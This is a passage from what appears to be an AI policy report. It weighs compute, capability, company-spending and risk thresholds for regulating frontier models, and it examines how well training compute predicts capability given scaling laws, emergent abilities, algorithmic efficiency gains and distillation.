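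Capability thresholds also give the government later notice, because a model can't be tested until it exists. With a compute threshold, the government could learn of the hundred-day training run described earlier before it began. The order allows developers to submit an unfinished model but doesn't require it, so the government might first see the model 30 days before outside partners do. By then, training is over and the company's own staff may have used the model for months.

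If a duty begins when someone finds a dangerous ability, developers also have a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider this incentive especially harmful because much of what the public knows about the risks comes from the companies. They add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that a law meant to produce that knowledge should not require it before it can apply.

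### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the few companies at the frontier, which they put at five to ten in the United States, instead of individual models. Their case against using compute begins with SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The same month, OpenAI introduced its o1 models, including o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

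Reasoning models do better when they reason for longer, but a training compute threshold doesn't count the inference compute this takes. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, and would be harder to apply.

Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism depends on their narrow definition of "training compute", which excludes reinforcement learning and other post-training. A threshold defined this way misses any growth in reinforcement learning. A law that included post-training would count the extra operations, but some cases would still be awkward. If a model keeps learning from its users after release, it is unclear when training ends. A company might also use a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient design, then use that design to train an equally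 capable model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should be covered because of where its design came from.

Their main argument would hold even if everyone agreed on how to count. They think many of the dangers come from a company's conduct as a whole, so rules that apply to one model at a time could miss them. A company might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might own a powerful autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, and create a serious risk by using them together. It might also use a model privately to trade on financial markets.

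American law already regulates some industries by product and others by company. Regulators approve each drug because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks because a financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank behind it fails. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because developers keep changing their models and millions of people may depend on the same system.

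Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A covered company might have to report regularly on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or using, and to report major decisions between those regular reports. Nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. Because the duty would apply continuously, the government could learn about a training run before it began.

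A trigger based on company spending can miss a small or new firm that trains large models. At the rental price of $2.80 per chip-hour used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $194 million. A start-up could pay for four such runs in a year, spend another $200 million on staff and experiments, and stay below the $1 billion trigger. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover it from the first run. Lowering the spending trigger would help, but it would also cover more of the smaller companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare.

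Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about large companies splitting their research among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier the trick would be easy to spot. They are more worried that dangerous abilities could spread to many firms behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They favor at least spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, while keeping the special rules for the leading companies.

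Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a compromise in which company-wide duties would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. This would cover the start-up in the example, as well as theft, sabotage and internal use at any company above the threshold, but it would bring back the problem of counting compute. They think it could be a sensible intermediate step. Some recent laws combine compute with a company's revenue.

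### Combining the thresholds

Koessler and colleagues argue that compute and capability thresholds serve different purposes and that a regulator can use both. They add a third kind, the risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Such limits are common in other industries. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

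For AI, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first choose the highest risk it would accept. It would then map the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and work out how capable the model could become before the risk exceeded that limit.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that society accepts at most 0.001 additional successful biological attacks a year because of a model. If ten groups attempt an attack each year and one of them can use the model, the model may raise that group's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. If safeguards stop nine out of ten such groups from getting help, the limit rises to 1 percentage point. Experts would then have to judge which test results correspond to an increase of that size.

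But nobody knows most of these numbers. If there are 100 attempts a year instead of ten, and the same share of groups can use the model, the acceptable increase falls by a factor of ten. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may give a very broad range and no clear line, and they recommend leaving a margin of safety. Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions but not to settle them.

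The table sets these three thresholds beside the company-based trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

| Basis | What it measures | When it is available | Proposed role | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Before training | Selects models for closer scrutiny | Small or specialised models |
| Company | Yearly spending on AI research | Before or during the year | Puts all of a company's frontier work under supervision | Small or new firms |
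| Capability | Results of tests | Once there is a model to test | Triggers extra safeguards | Abilities that testers miss |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Only as a rough estimate | Helps set capability thresholds | Unreliable estimates |

In a combined system, the government would use compute to choose which models to examine and test results to decide which safeguards they need. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided" for this reason. But if the government chooses models by compute alone, a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested.

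### The facts in dispute

How often that would happen depends partly on whether the most capable models are still the ones trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that this had consistently been true of frontier language models. Hooker's leaderboard figures are consistent with this, because a small model can beat an older large one without being the best available. But they suggest that an ability that first appears in a large model may soon appear in smaller ones.

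The two camps therefore disagree about how quickly better algorithms and longer reasoning reduce the training compute needed for a given ability. If a dangerous ability takes several years to spread from the largest models to small ones, a regulator has time to find it and prepare. If it takes a few months, neither a compute threshold nor a rule that covers only the biggest spenders gives much protection.

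They also disagree about how much of the danger comes from a company's conduct, such as poor security or careless internal use, and how much from particular models. All sides need to know what a government can find out without relying on a developer's word. If the government can't check compute or spending before a model is in use, neither gives it reliable early warning.

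## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

Both sides of the argument over thresholds accept that more training compute usually makes a better model, but how well compute predicts ability depends on what is being measured. If one team trains all the models in the same way, compute predicts their average error at guessing the next word very closely. It predicts exam scores less well, and the specific dangerous abilities that concern Hooker are even harder to predict.

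### Compute and prediction error

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large text. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.7.

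A developer can use extra compute to lower the loss by enlarging the network, so that it can represent more of the patterns in language, or by training it on more text, which includes enough examples of rare patterns for the network to learn them. Doing only one of these soon brings diminishing returns.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When neither model size nor data was the limiting factor, loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so every tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent. Models that predicted the training text better also predicted other kinds of text better.

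Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind on a larger scale, training over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that developers had been dividing their compute badly between network size and training text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a network 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much text, but the new study concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times.

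DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on over four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

The DeepMind team summarised its results in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

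L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the loss added by the network's limited size and by the limited amount of training text. The team's constants were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a graph from the DeepMind paper, and refitted the formula. The original paper had rounded β too far, and its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit, which the DeepMind team confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The old formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla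 on 20. The corrected formula recommends about 20, so the main finding still holds.

With the corrected constants, the formula gives the following losses for Chinchilla and for a model trained with ten times as much compute, with model size and the amount of training text increased by the same factor.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion |
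| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.43 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 2.7% (3.5% with DeepMind's own constants). The typical probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. A perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%, so this small improvement removes a third of the avoidable error. Kaplan and colleagues' rule would have predicted an 11% fall in loss. Their rule puts no floor under the loss, though they recognised that the trend would have to flatten eventually.

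In the controlled experiments compared in *Skaling* (2026), the formula accounts for over 99% of the variation in loss when researchers fit it to a full grid of model sizes and data amounts. Its errors were three to six times larger for models far outside the fitted range, and developers use such formulas to forecast runs much bigger than any they have done. A company can still predict its own next model's loss quite accurately. But the constants depend on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so a regulator can't use one company's constants to rank another's models.

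### From error to exam scores

No one can tell from a loss of 1.92 whether a model can pass a chemistry exam. To find out how compute relates to exam scores, researchers have to compare models that different companies built in different ways.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates each model's compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens and corrects the scores for lucky guesses. Since no score can exceed 100%, it fits an S-shaped curve, on which extra compute adds most in the middle of the range. Among models from the same developer and period, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.2. That would raise a score of 20% to about 35%, 50% to 69%, and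 80% to 90%.

Compute has a strong average effect on scores, but it predicts a single model's score poorly. It accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, and adding the release period and the developer brought the total to 53%. Even after the researchers allowed for those two factors, the major developers' models varied widely in how efficiently they used compute. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. If the average model with a given amount of compute scored 50%, a model at the 90th percentile would score about 65% with the same compute, and one at the 10th about 35%.

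Some of this scatter comes from the sample. Most of the models are fine-tuned versions of 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues recorded the base model's training data for each version. Many models therefore have the same estimated compute but different scores, and the estimates cannot explain those differences. The 32% probably understates how well compute predicts the scores of models trained from scratch.

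The same paper attributes 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute, but this figure has a weaker basis than the 32%. It comes from the top models of an early and a late period, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, whose scores were split into the parts that the regression assigns to compute, date, developer and everything else. The figure also depends on GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they warn that the site's figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate, which seems to be inferred from test scores, is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 60 times lower.

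Compute accounts for more than 100% of the gain between the two models under the higher estimate, but only about 60% under the lower one with the same curve. The percentage may therefore be unreliable, but the direction of the result looks sound, because Mertens and colleagues still found compute to be the main driver at the frontier when they repeated their analysis without any LifeArchitect.ai figures.

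The study also found hints that extra training compute helps larger models less. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by 3.0 among the 61 smaller models from major developers, but by only 1.6 among the 61 larger ones. Legal thresholds apply to the larger models. The study left out ten reasoning models because it had no data on the inference compute they use.

Results from other exams look similar. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. On hard mathematics problems the gain is 17 points, with more scatter. These trends exclude many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of their compute.

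### Do abilities appear suddenly?

An average score over hundreds of exam questions can rise steadily while a particular ability stays at zero and then appears. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many cases of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, which they called emergent. These gains could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost every short arithmetic problem wrong until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved steeply. On MMLU, models trained with 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did far better.

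Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers mark the answers. If an addition problem has a five-digit answer and earns credit only when all five digits are right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score 3%. At 80% per digit it will score 33%, and at 95% it will score 77%. Gradual improvement on each digit therefore looks like a jump in the score.

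"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that the sudden jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic scores became smooth curves when nearly correct answers got partial credit. On BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match with the right answer. The paper also showed that a strict enough scoring rule could make image models seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

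The reply is convincing about arithmetic, but it should not reassure regulators much, because many dangerous tasks resemble the harsh marking scheme in that one mistake can mean failure. An attack on a computer network may need 20 steps in a row to succeed. If a model manages each step 90% of the time, and failures are independent, it completes the attack in 12% of attempts. At 95% it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. A modest improvement in the underlying skill, even a smooth one, can therefore turn an unreliable tool into a dangerous one.

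Schaeffer and colleagues do offer a better way to watch for danger. A tester who records how many of the 20 steps a model completes can see progress long before it finishes an attack, and can compare models of increasing size to see how fast that number rises. But the tester has to know in advance which steps to measure, and real attacks may allow retries or shortcuts that the simple multiplication ignores. Compute alone gives no such warning. A regulator can use it to identify models large enough to deserve testing, but not to decide which abilities to test for.

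### The capability index

A single exam also can't show how far apart two models are when both score near the maximum. A model that scores 98% on an old test may be far better than one that scores 97%. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests of different difficulty into one scale, on which the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. When the index was new, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index. The method uses no information about compute or release dates, so if the index rises with compute, that relation isn't built into the method.

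Developers can raise a model's score on the index by tuning it to do well on popular tests, and a highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its field. Scores on most individual tests follow the index closely. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46.

Within each generation of Meta's Llama models, which are built with similar methods at several sizes, the larger models take more compute to train and almost always score higher on the index. In the values Epoch AI published with data to December 2025, the original LLaMA models rise with every step in size, from 91 points at 7 billion parameters to 109 at 65 billion. The Llama 2 models go from 94 at 7 billion to 114 at 70 billion, although the 34-billion version scores half a point below the 13-billion one.

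It is harder to predict how much a model will improve with more compute. In Llama 2, a model with ten times the parameters scored 19 points higher. In Llama 3.1, the 70-billion-parameter model scored nearly 10 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter model, but the next larger model, trained with six times as much compute as the 70-billion one, gained less than 3 more. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that this slowdown may be partly noise.

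The link between training compute and capability is considerably weaker across models from different companies. The table lists eight models from 2024 whose compute figures come from their size and data, their hardware or their cost, rather than their test scores.

| Model | Month in 2024 | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | July | 7.2 × 10^23 | 115.5 | 94–121 |
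| DeepSeek-V2 | May | 1.0 × 10^24 | 125.5 | 116–129 |
| Qwen2-72B | June | 3.0 × 10^24 | 125.3 | 112–128 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July | 6.3 × 10^24 | 125.1 | 114–128 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September | 7.9 × 10^24 | 129.3 | 120–132 |
| Mistral Large | February | 1.1 × 10^25 | 120.9 | 108–124 |
| Grok-2 | December | 3.0 × 10^25 | 130.4 | 122–132 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127.7 | 115–131 |

A linear fit on the logarithm of compute accounts for about 42% of the variation in these scores, with a predicted gain of 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. That result depends mostly on the smallest model, Llama 3.1-8B. Without it, the figure drops from 42% to 13%, although the remaining seven models still span a 38-fold range of compute. DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1-70B have nearly the same score, although the Llama model took six times the compute. Eight models are far too few for a precise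 estimate, but they suggest that compute separates small models from large ones much better than it ranks the large ones.

### Did the largest run give the best model?

In September 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest published estimate of training compute, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). If compute reliably predicted how the leading models rank, Grok 4 should have been the most capable.

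On the Epoch AI index, Grok 4 scored 147.4, with a range of 144.6 to 150.0. OpenAI's o3-pro, released a month earlier, scored 148.8, with a range of 146.9 to 153.7. The ranges overlap, so Grok 4 could be the better of the two. GPT-5 followed in August with 150. Grok 4 came from the largest known training run and was one of the three or four best models in the world, though probably not the best. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for o3-pro or GPT-5, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them used more than Grok 4.

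Training compute explains less of Grok 4's improvement over xAI's previous model, Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and it scored 138.7. Grok 4 scored nearly 9 points higher with perhaps 10% more compute. xAI seems to have given both models about the same pre-training and put the additional effort into reinforcement learning.

Even the 10% is doubtful. Epoch AI bases its estimate for Grok 4 on public statements by xAI, which are often vague. From these it derives 246 million hours on H100 chips. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for a typical run, that would come to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than the figure for Grok 3.

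A regulator who examined only models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have missed DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the world when it came out in January 2025. R1 scored 139.3, within 3 points of o1, the leading model at the time, and slightly above Grok 3. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 3's training compute. R1 is a reasoning model, so it makes up part of the difference by thinking for longer when people use it.

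A model trained with a lot of compute can also do worse than expected at a particular skill. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 scores 3 points higher than that model on the general index. Someone worried about cyberattacks would have learned more from the coding result than from the index.

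### Comparing models across years

Compute and ability have both risen a lot over several years, so comparing only the best model of each year makes the effect of compute look two or three times as large as it is. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 125.8. Grok 4 took about 24 times as much and scores 21.6 points more, or nearly 16 points for each tenfold increase. But a tenfold increase brought only about 5 points among the 2024 models in the table, and about 7 across the three sizes of Llama 3.1. Most of the gain between GPT-4 and Grok 4 therefore probably came from other things that improved over the same period, including algorithms, data and post-training.

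The best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown at a steady fivefold a year since 2020, so something besides total compute must have changed.

The evidence is thinnest for the newest models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November 2026. Most compute totals for recent models are secret, so it is hard to compare these scores with training compute. Epoch AI also changed the index's statistical method that month, so new scores may not be comparable with those quoted here.

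### What else could explain the link

Companies with more chips usually also have more engineers, better data and more room for experiments, so some of the ability that seems to come from compute may come from these other advantages. Mertens and colleagues partly deal with this by comparing each developer's models with one another, which removes any advantage that stays constant throughout the period but not one that grows along with the company's clusters. If a firm doubles its research staff in the same year as it buys ten times as many chips, the regression attributes the gains from both to compute.

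Companies also choose which designs to train on a large scale. They try many ideas on small models, give the most compute to the ones that work, and may never release the models from large runs that fail. The released models therefore make compute look like a more reliable predictor of capability than it was for the companies when they chose what to train.

The experiments by Kaplan and by Hoffmann avoid these problems because in each, a single team varied the compute and kept nearly everything else the same. They show that more compute lowers the loss, but they can't show how much of the difference between a Google model and an Alibaba model is due to compute.

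The policy determines how much it matters whether compute causes a model's abilities or only correlates with them. A regulator using compute as a filter only needs the capable models to be among those trained with the most compute, whether chips or engineers made them capable. Compute may even work better as a filter if it is partly a sign of a rich and skilled company. But a cap on training compute reduces danger only to the extent that compute itself causes the abilities, since the company would still have its engineers and data.

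Epoch AI inferred the training compute of some models, including Claude 3 Opus and probably GPT-4o, from their test scores. Those figures can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because they assume it does. But when Epoch AI checked this method on a handful of models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is some evidence that compute and test scores are related, though Epoch AI had limited the comparison to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. For DeepSeek-V2, the method's estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

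Researchers could settle much of this if they had the training compute of every large model, released or abandoned, with pre-training and post-training listed separately. They would also have to test all the models under the same conditions, with a fixed limit on how long each may reason. Comparing several model sizes from each developer would separate the effect of compute from that of the company. It would also help to know the size of each company's research effort. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) makes a start by estimating how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

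To find out whether compute predicts specific dangerous abilities, testers would have to score partial progress on tasks such as network attacks and publish a forecast for the next model before its developer trains it. If the forecasts were right for several models in a row, a regulator could begin to treat compute as a warning of those abilities. AI companies already have most of the data needed, but Epoch AI has far fewer compute figures for closed models than for open ones, especially among recent releases.

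## Whether better algorithms and longer reasoning break the link

The same amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year. A good model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 can do far more than one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2023, so no fixed number of FLOP corresponds to the same level of danger over time. Supporters and critics of thresholds agree on this but disagree about whether the largest training runs still produce the most capable models first.

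### Gains that need no larger run

Developers measure an algorithmic improvement by its "compute multiplier". A multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, as Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown told investors in a video described in Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026). Multipliers compound, so if a new network design has a multiplier of 1.5 and a new training procedure has a multiplier of 2, the developer needs only a third of the original compute. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on the same compute through a gain of this kind.

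Better data has a similar effect, because a network trained on fewer duplicates and less junk learns more from each operation. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh suspects that most recent progress came from data and that models have hardly improved at learning from a given amount of it. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens or hundreds of trillions.

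Reinforcement learning can be seen as a way of making data. If a model solves a hard problem once in 500 attempts, the developer can let it try 2,000 times and use a program to find the correct answers, of which there will be about four. Training on those four makes similar solutions more likely. If the model never succeeds, the developer has nothing to train it on. Dwarkesh argues that this is why companies also pay human experts for huge numbers of worked examples.

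Anthropic's figures give an idea of how much post-training can add. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had the same pre-training loss, 0.279, so the later models were no better at predicting text after pre-training. Their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch AI index still rose, from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

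There is some dispute about whether the methods applied after pre-training add new ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that pre-training creates a model's intelligence and that the later methods mostly harness it. In support, he published the loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. If he is right, the pre-training run limits what anyone can later draw out of the model. But GPT-4.5 scored 12 points less than o3 on Anthropic's index, despite having a lower loss (0.876 against 0.902). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, objects to basing limits on loss, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning altogether.

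A law that covers post-training can at least include reinforcement learning, but distillation is harder to deal with. The teacher model's answers already contain the reasoning that its developer paid to find, so the student's developer doesn't have to repeat the failed attempts that led to it. In *What I learned this week*, Dwarkesh guesses that a trillion tokens from a frontier model might be enough to capture most of its value, though he says he has no idea whether that is correct. Those tokens would cost $25 million at the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6. Training a 50-billion-parameter student on them would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the European threshold.

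Companies try to prevent this by hiding their models' chains of reasoning. Dwarkesh doubts that hiding them works, because a customer can ask the model to write its reasoning into the answer. When a model edits files on the customer's own computer, the customer also sees every step.

### How fast the requirement falls

The standard estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of nearly 3 a year. The estimate comes from fitting a scaling law, with an added term for the date, to over 200 results on standard texts from models published in that period. Its 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

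Two estimates from late 2025 are higher. Epoch AI used test scores instead of loss and got a factor of about 6 a year, with a wide margin of error. A researcher at MIRI, the group behind the draft treaty, estimated how much less compute a latecomer needs to match an earlier developer's score, and got a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

The table applies these rates to an ability that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023. The chip counts and rental costs assume, as before, 40% utilisation and $2.80 per chip-hour.

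| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after three years | H100-class chips for 100 days | Rent | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | about 1,070 | $7.2 million | 25 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | about 130 | $900,000 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 7 | $47,000 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 1 chip, for 13 days | $900 | 7 months |

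Even at the slowest rate, the ability drops below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in just over two years.

The estimates differ largely because they hold different things fixed. Loss on a standard text misses everything that happens after pre-training and most of the benefit of distillation. Test scores include both, but they also rise when exam questions leak into the training data or when a developer tunes a model for popular tests. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length, which moves some of the compute from training to use without removing it. A latecomer can copy methods that the leader had to discover, so efficiency should improve faster for developers catching up than at the frontier.

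The models compared in the previous section suggest that later models can catch up quickly. Fourteen months after GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2 came within half a point of it on Epoch AI's index with 21 times less training compute, a reduction of roughly 14-fold a year. But this is only one pair of models, and the range around DeepSeek-V2's score extends down to 116, so the real reduction in compute needed to match GPT-4 could be much smaller.

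The compute needed to match a given score has fallen much more slowly for very small models. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, who beat GPT-2's score in about three hours on eight H100s for $73. Karpathy says the cost fell 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5 times a year, but a lot of that came from cheaper computing. A TPU v3 performs about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second at most, so OpenAI's chips could have performed 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in that week, while Karpathy's could have performed 9 × 10^19 in his three hours. If both runs used a similar share of their chips' capacity, the compute fell about 27-fold, or 1.6 times a year.

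Karpathy's result also makes the table's last row hard to believe. That row would mean that a model trained with about 13 times the compute of his GPT-2 replica could now match one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2023. A 60-fold yearly gain may describe the progress of a developer that is catching up, over some months and at some scores, but compounding it over three years is unjustified.

Companies know their own multipliers but rarely publish them. Anthropic's presentation to investors included a chart of its pre-training multiplier for code from July 2024 to October 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left the company in September, called the curve "superexponential", meaning that the rate of efficiency improvement is itself increasing, and said that Anthropic could already retrain its Mythos model with a fraction of the original compute. But the vertical axis has no numbers, so readers can't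 tell from the chart whether the rate is 3 or 30. A footnote also describes the positions of the points as approximate and illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote left the chart without content, according to Infobae, while a former Anthropic employee dismissed it as ordinary legal wording.

### Who gets there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that efficiency has two effects. More developers can reach an existing level of ability (the access effect), and every developer can reach a higher level with the same compute (the performance effect). Developers who use the most compute still reach the highest level, so new dangers should appear first in their models.

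Suppose a leader trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, a follower uses 10^24, and the compute needed for any given ability falls sixfold a year. After a year, the same amounts of compute let the leader build what would previously have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP and the follower what would have taken 6 × 10^24, so the leader is still ahead by a factor of 100. If neither uses more compute, the follower matches the leader's original capability after about two years and seven months. This would take more than four years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and about 13 months if it fell sixtyfold. Governments could use the interval to test the leader's model and prepare for many others to have similar ones.

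The argument holds if companies have roughly the same algorithms and extra compute keeps adding useful ability. A company with secret algorithms that make its compute ten times as effective can beat a rival with five times as much compute. And if the leader's gains level off while the follower's continue, the follower catches up sooner.

DeepSeek is the obvious test. According to its December 2024 technical report, the company trained DeepSeek-V3 using 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. The chip-hours match that total if the chips ran at about a third of their maximum speed, so the low total looks credible. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, the reasoning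 model that came within 3 points of OpenAI's o1.

DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. Pilz, Heim and Brown would expect that order if OpenAI used more compute than DeepSeek, though OpenAI hasn't published a figure for o1. But four months is little time to test a new kind of model, and even less to pass a law about it.

How long a follower takes depends partly on what it can copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. This implies that following closely has cut the delay by about half. Developers can follow through distillation, by adopting methods that an American company has already shown to work, by buying the same practice tasks for reinforcement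 learning once they have become cheaper, and by spying. A compute threshold won't restore any of the lost delay, but a government could try to restore some of it by getting companies to guard their models and methods better.

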